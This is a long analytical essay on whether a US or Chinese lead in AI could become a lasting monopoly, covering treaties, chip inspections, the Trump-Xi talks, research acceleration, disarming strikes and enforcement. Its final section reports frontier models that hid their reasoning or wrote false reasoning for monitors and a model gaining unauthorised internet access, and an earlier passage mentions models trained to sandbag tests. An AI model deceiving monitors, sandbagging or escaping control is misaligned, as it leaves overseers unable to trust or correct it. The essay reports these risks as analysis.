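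A copy of the weights on Chinese territory would be much harder to withdraw, but it would end the monopoly as soon as China had enough chips to run it. A middle course is to share what the model produces instead of the model itself, such as money, new medicines or designs for power plants. China could keep a medicine whatever happened later. But medicines wouldn't protect it from an American attack, so this offer suits countries that mainly fear poverty better than those that fear conquest.

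An international project would go further, with several governments jointly owning the chips and the model. The Baruch Plan proposed something similar for atomic energy and failed. A more successful precedent is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. The members build parts of the machine, partly so that all of them learn how to build it. ITER is many years late, and such a delay would matter more for an AI project trying to stay ahead of secret competitors than it does for a fusion experiment.

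The project's location would be one of the hardest questions. If all its chips were in Nevada, the United States could expel the other members and keep them, much as Egypt took over the Suez Canal Company in 1956. To prevent this, the members could spread the chips among several countries and divide the encryption key so that no single government could run the model alone. The result would still be a monopoly, but a shared one, and countries outside the project could still be dominated by a group whose members might restrain one another.

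### Limits that inspectors could check

The United States and China could instead agree that neither would train a model above a certain size. Each would then need to know that the other was obeying. Inspectors would look for three things:

- **Chips.** They would count the AI chips leaving factories and check that each one was at a declared site.
- **Power.** A site using far more electricity than its declared chips need might contain undeclared ones.
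- **Large training runs.** They would check what the declared chips had been calculating, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

There is a good precedent in arms control for counting chips. Under a 1987 treaty banning some types of missile, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for nearly 13 years and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A few factories make nearly all the best AI chips, so inspectors could watch them too. But millions of chips are already in use, and smugglers have moved many of them.

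Checking what chips are used for is harder. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. A developer would also keep a record of its training, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. They could examine just a sample of the chips. If a country used 5,000 of its million declared chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of about 600 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method assumes that the records are honest, and it wouldn't find chips at a covert site.

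Patell and Guest think the same gap weakens any guarantee about American AI. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and be confident that there were no others. Patell and Guest describe the technology for checking known systems as fairly new, and cite an estimate that hardware able to enforce limits on them might take several years to develop.

Inspections also create risks for the country that allows them. Inspectors may copy the best ideas in its training code, or learn enough about a data centre's cooling system to help their own country bomb it. Nuclear experts faced a similar problem with warheads. Around 2000, American and Russian specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on equipment that could measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a red or green light. An AI version might be a sealed computer that tested a model and reported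 only whether it had exceeded the limit. However, both governments would have to trust the computer, and a developer might train its model to do badly on the test to hide its abilities.

Even good inspections can't stop a government from leaving an agreement. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018. Chinese officials would know this history when considering an American offer.

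If an agreement set the same limit for both countries, neither could build superintelligence, so neither could monopolise it. The United States might remain a few months ahead, but it would give up the chance to turn that lead into dominance. A treaty that let the United States continue while China stopped would give the United States a legal monopoly, and China would have little reason to sign it unless it was already losing badly.

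### Preparing to come second

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. They could begin by cooperating against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. He admits the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem, so his plan relies mainly on making the United States more resilient. It would strengthen its infrastructure and spread out its AI sites so that an attack couldn't stop its work or prevent it from retaliating.

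The promise not to attack would mostly benefit the leading country. If Mazarr is right that AI will improve gradually and unevenly, the other country can keep up and loses little by agreeing. But if one country suddenly pulled away, its rival would be bound by its promise not to interfere when interfering mattered most, and would probably break it. Some of his resilience measures also conflict with reassurance. He suggests concealing parts of the AI system, which would protect them from attack but make inspections less convincing.

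*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. The idea draws on the Cold War, when forces that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate made striking first less attractive.

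China could adopt the same strategy without trusting anyone or signing anything, a great advantage over a treaty. If both countries succeeded, one could still monopolise the best AI, but it would gain much less power by doing so. It is hard, though, to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented. Hardened computer networks and mobile missiles would help against many threats, but a government couldn't know whether they would be enough against a superintelligence.

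### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials tried to discuss these dangers in Switzerland in 2024. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw American proposals for limits as "a trap". But that November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

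Trump has sent mixed signals. Before his talks with Xi in Washington in September 2026, he said that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). The two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that they would also discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, but had signed nothing binding.

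Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders there that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules (News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed on basic safeguards.

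Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a more specific account the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These rules differ, since an air-defence system that shot down a missile by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

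The official Chinese account is much less detailed. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article presents this as Xi's view and does not mention military uses of AI or any agreement on AI. It does report that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship.

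Bessent's account is weak evidence of a Chinese commitment. Xi may have accepted more in private than the short official summary shows, but a government loses less by breaking a promise it hasn't told its own public about.

Bessent's version, even if China fully accepts it, limits how armies use AI but not how capable the AI may become, so a country could obey it and still build a monopoly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

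Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Patell and Guest think regular talks can help a little with the type shift problem, because they give each government repeated chances to see whether the other's aims are changing. A working channel for reporting incidents would be useful sooner, because it could help keep either government from mistaking an accident at a data centre for sabotage.

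## Could a monopoly last?

Suppose an American state programme is three months ahead of China when it hands its research over to AI systems, which make the research ten times faster. By the time China can do the same, the Americans have made progress that would previously have taken 30 months. Hendrycks and colleagues think a lead gained through such an "intelligence recursion" might last for years or even indefinitely. But the lead might also shrink back to three months before the Americans had built anything with it.

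### Three months become thirty

The outcome depends heavily on whether China starts its own recursion and how long each recursion lasts. The table gives the American lead in months of progress at the pace of ordinary research, and assumes that both countries' recursions run ten times as fast.

| Months since the American recursion began | China never starts one | China starts one at month 3 | China starts one at month 3, and each country slows to the old pace after 30 months' worth of progress |
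|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 57 | 30 | 3 |
| 12 | 111 | 30 | 3 |

If recursive self-improvement stops in both countries after producing 30 months' worth of progress, the American lead exceeds a year's worth of progress for only four months, then returns to its original size. If it continues in both, the lead stays at 30 months' worth of progress, but China still reaches each American level three months later.

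Diminishing returns could end a recursion. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, asked whether better software would speed up AI research faster than new improvements became harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of the software's efficiency takes four months, after which the programme can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes three months and the third two and a quarter. In theory any number of doublings would then fit into 16 months, so some other limit would have to stop the process. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the first three take four, six and nine months, and the recursion slows.

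Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed there was about a 60 per cent chance that a software recursion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

Experiments are another limit, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which progress comes partly from training on more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve roughly two and a half to three times as fast to double the overall pace. She treats labour and experiments as equally important for finding methods, so doubling the rate of discovery without extra chips for experiments takes four times the labour. After allowing for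 problems getting harder, she estimates that AI must speed up a company's researchers about tenfold to double the company's pace of progress.

Cotra's figures imply that better methods account for between half and two-thirds of ordinary progress. On the same assumptions, making overall progress ten times as fast would require methods to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast. That would take 210 to 360 times the labour, even before the problems got harder. A programme might have that much labour. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, which would equal a million people. But the chips running those copies couldn't run experiments at the same time. If experiments limit progress more than Cotra assumes, extra labour would soon stop helping.

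The model also suggests that a rival could start in time and still fall behind. A country with a fifth of the chips could run only a fifth as many AI researchers and experiments, so it would make discoveries at about a fifth of the pace. If China began at month 3 and went only twice as fast as before, it would need 15 months to make the progress the Americans had made in three.

A Chinese attempt at a monopoly would have the opposite problem, because the United States has more chips and could use them to catch up. If China began recursive self-improvement three months before the United States and progressed twice as fast as before, it would be ahead by what used to be six months of progress when the Americans began. If the Americans then progressed at ten times the old pace, they would catch up in about three weeks. However, this assumes that the United States has pooled its chips. The largest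 single American project has only about as many chips as the whole of China, so on its own it would have no such advantage in speed.

### How much faster is research now?

No laboratory has publicly reported recursive self-improvement without human researchers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came closest to measuring a partial form of it when its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Other analyses of the test scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

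Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models. That is close to her estimate of ten, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

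At twice the old pace, a three-month lead is worth six months of ordinary progress, which probably wouldn't let anyone dominate a great power. The important question is whether the pace will keep rising. Lorica says METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra also gets superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls that extrapolation naive.

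Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

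According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had an AI "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still decide what to study and which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments its staff run.

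OpenAI also published scores for how well 13 models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs or more code in the training data could explain some of the change, so research isn't necessarily going seven times faster.

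AI is also improving quickly at longer tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. They found that the length of task a model completes half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If that trend held, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of a person's work, in about another 22 months.

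AI models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. To improve itself recursively, an AI would also need to choose good research directions, and it may take months to learn whether one was good.

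Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that test scores badly overstate what AI can do in a working laboratory. He extrapolates from the scores to an AI that completes 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time, but his estimate from OpenAI's internal data is only about 12 minutes. This 133-fold gap is somewhat exaggerated because it compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's. When he compares the same models, the gap is 33-fold.

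*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving running models. An assistant that fails half the time can still be very useful to a researcher, because she can throw away its bad work, but a programme without researchers can't rely on anyone to do that. If AI gets each step of a 20-step project right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time, unless it can find its own errors.

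This probably explains why Anthropic's staff can work much faster but are still needed. A sudden change is also possible, since raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the success rate for the whole project to 82 per cent. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that experts brought together by CSET, the Georgetown research centre, disagreed about where this leads. Some see the beginning of a rapid acceleration, and others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

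### Disarming a nuclear power

As long as Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, the United States wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage over them.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". With subnuclear dominance, a country could overwhelm its enemies with AI-designed drones, electromagnetic weapons or a cyberattack that wrecked their infrastructure, but those enemies could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a strategic monopoly, it could prevent nuclear retaliation too. Their suggested methods include making the oceans "transparent" so that submarines can't hide, finding every mobile missile launcher, confusing the enemy about what is happening, and shooting down any remaining missiles. They compare the first country to gain such a monopoly to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

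An attacker would have to keep track of a submarine after finding it. If the attacker loses one moving at 10 kilometres an hour, then after 12 hours it could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square kilometres, larger than Switzerland. Launchers on lorries are easier to see but move faster. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 20 kilometres away by then. The attacker would have to keep watching every target and correct its weapons' aim in flight, or attack from much closer.

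A disarming strike would also have to be almost perfect. Suppose the defender has 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one missile, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. There is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one survives. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

If missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the missiles that escaped the first strike, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 10 per cent. But a single surviving submarine could launch a dozen or more missiles at once. These estimates also assume that each failure is independent, but a decoy that fooled the attacker's sensors in one place would probably fool them everywhere, and then dozens of launchers might survive.

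During the Cold War, governments prepared for an enemy that would disable their command systems to stop the order to fire, which looks easier than attacking the weapons themselves. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The letters are kept in safes on the submarines, where hackers can't alter them. Russia built a system that could pass on a launch order after its leaders were dead.

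In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not make a disarming strike reliable or a defence perfect. The attacker couldn't test its plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly doubted that AI will end the great powers' vulnerability to one another, because an attacker would need to be almost certain that a very complicated operation would succeed.

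Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that these countermeasures work only against threats the defender can foresee. Their list includes "unknown unknowns", and a superintelligence might well find a method that no person has thought of. That is a fair point, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. Their own account of Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative also supports the sceptics. The United States spent heavily on defences against nuclear missiles, but they write that an impermeable defence proved unfeasible.

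The attacker's hardest problem is probably that it can't fully test a first strike in advance. A superintelligence might give the strike a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and it might be right, but the American president would have to trust a forecast about an operation nobody had ever tried, with his own cities at stake. A leader already winning by other means would have little reason to take that chance. But he might use the same AI against Chinese data centres, betting that Beijing wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. Dominance below the nuclear level could therefore be enough for a monopoly over AI, although it wouldn't force China to accept American orders on everything else.

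### From a design to a weapon

Even if an AI designed a perfect submarine detector, people would still have to build thousands of them and put them in the sea. The US Marine Corps declared its first squadron of F-35 fighters ready for combat in July 2015, almost 14 years after Lockheed Martin won the contract in October 2001. A government in a hurry can go much faster. The Manhattan Project took about three years from the army's first involvement to a bomb, and Ukrainian workshops have put new types of drone into use within weeks. A sensor network covering the oceans, or enough interceptors to stop hundreds of missiles, would be a much larger job.

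If such a project took three years, a three-month lead in AI would matter little by itself, because China would have the same kind of AI for nearly all of that time. It could watch the Americans build the system while designing decoys against it and starting on a system of its own. If the recursion kept the lead at 30 months' worth of progress, American designs would stay well ahead and the project would matter more. Even then, Chinese engineers would only need to find something that fooled the detector, without having to match it.

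Software is the exception because the leader could use a new cyberweapon as soon as it worked. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A cyberattack could therefore happen within a three-month window, so Chinese officials might worry about it first. But its effects could be hard to sustain. Once the victim knew how the attackers had got in, it could replace the software or disconnect the machines. An attack on data centres would have to keep working for as long as the leader wanted its monopoly.

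If AI could design robots that built factories, which in turn built more robots, construction time could also fall from three years to one. But ordinary factories would still have to make the first robots, so the delay would be longest at the beginning, when the leader's advantage was least certain.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country with a large enough economy might not need weapons to dominate. In 2025 Tom Davidson asked, in a paper for Forethought, whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anybody. The idea is that AI and robots can do people's work, and a country can build them much faster than it can raise children. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect chips to become the basis of economic power, because chips turn money directly into labour.

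With steady growth, a country that leads in AI increases its share of world output only until the others copy its technology. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would produce half of the total in a little under five years and 90 per cent in about 14. But if the other countries copied its technology after three years and then grew as fast, its share would stop rising at about 40 per cent.

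Davidson's argument relies on growth that keeps accelerating. Suppose an economy doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, then in six months. After seven and a half years it is 16 times as large. Suppose a second economy starts at half the size and is one doubling behind on the same path, so its next doubling takes eight years. By then the second economy hasn't quite doubled, and the first has gone from twice its size to about 17 times its size. The gap widens this much even though the leader has taken nothing from its rival and the rival's economy is growing faster than most economies do today.

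This is the most peaceful way a small lead could turn into lasting dominance, and it doesn't require a breakthrough weapon. But it assumes that the smaller country can learn nothing from the larger one. Chinese firms have usually been good at copying. A country that can buy the leader's robots, steal their designs or attract its investors doesn't have to go through every stage alone. The leader would also need metals, energy and land, and if it bought them abroad, its growth would enrich the sellers. The leader could refuse to sell its best machines, but it would then give up some of that trade.

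A larger economy wouldn't remove a rival's nuclear weapons either. North Korea's economy is perhaps a thousandth the size of America's, yet the United States hesitates to attack it. Fearon argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. But a country with 17 times its rival's output could afford sensors and interceptors that look far too expensive now. The economic route might therefore lead to a decisive strategic advantage after a decade or so, provided the rival didn't catch up or attack first.

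### Keeping everyone else out

However it got ahead, a monopolist would have to stop other countries from building equally advanced AI later. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. To keep a monopoly, it would have to restrict access almost everywhere and prevent China from making its own chips. It would need to control the chipmaking equipment that allies sell permanently, and eventually to close or take over foreign chip factories.

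Better methods would make this harder every year. If they improve threefold a year, as Parshall estimates, work that takes a million H100s today would need about 1,400 in six years, few enough that satellites could miss them. Inspectors would first have to watch a few hundred large data centres, later tens of thousands of ordinary buildings, and eventually perhaps universities and individual researchers.

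A recursion would shorten that timetable. At ten times the old pace, the leader could find six years' worth of better methods in about seven months. Its own models would be far ahead by then, but faster research would also increase the damage a single spy could do. With one leaked document, any country with 1,400 good chips could reach the point where the leader's recursion began.

A superintelligence could help a country enforce its monopoly. It might read intercepted messages, spot suspicious purchases and break into foreign computers far more thoroughly than any intelligence agency can. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government unshakable. A monopolist that had to watch every laboratory on earth would need something close to that system abroad, and it would be hard to keep the system from being used at home.

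Some governments would refuse to cooperate, so the monopolist would need to be willing to use force, and RAND's researchers think it might be. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons during the four-year American monopoly, but China and Russia have them now, so each raid on one of their laboratories would risk nuclear war. If each raid carried a 1 per cent risk, 20 raids would carry an 18 per cent risk.

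A less violent monopolist could give other countries limited access to its models and punish only those that tried to build their own. That would probably satisfy many countries, but not the ones most able to compete, and the monopolist would have to maintain this arrangement for decades.

### Who would control the superintelligence?

All this assumes that the AI does what the state wants. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people started a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards, losing control would be "highly likely and the default". The safeguards they know of are only partly reliable, and nobody can safely practise the later stages, because a failed rehearsal might itself be the disaster. If the country that won the race lost control, no government would control its AI, so no country would have a monopoly.

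Even a small risk of losing control of each new generation of AI would add up. Suppose each generation designs the next and has a 2 per cent chance of escaping control. After 20 generations, the chance that at least one has escaped is 33 per cent. Pausing to test each generation might reduce the risk, but every pause would shorten the country's lead over its rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept such odds if they thought the alternative was defeat. They contrast this with a story from the Manhattan Project, when scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how large a risk would be acceptable, and Compton said three in a million.

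AI companies already have trouble controlling their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some staff think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

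Her sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't see the tests, but the companies' behaviour supports much of what the sources say. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had promised to restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its strongest models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

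A state programme would face the same problem with more at stake. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future models inside the companies, much as a closed programme would. That would stop both distillation and misuse by criminals. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model that runs a secret programme's research has access to the programme's code and chips and to the training of its own successor, so it could do serious harm even without outside customers. Secrecy would also leave fewer people able to notice if something went wrong.

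Control might be easier if trustworthy AI could do safety research as quickly as it did other work, which is one reason OpenAI gives for automating research. But the programme would have to know that the models were trustworthy before relying on their work, and one researcher warned Mills that models smarter than people will be able to trick them.

OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of a three-month lead. A country with that lead could take several such pauses and stay ahead. But if it had to pause for a year to learn how to control a superintelligence, it would lose its monopoly unless its rivals paused too.
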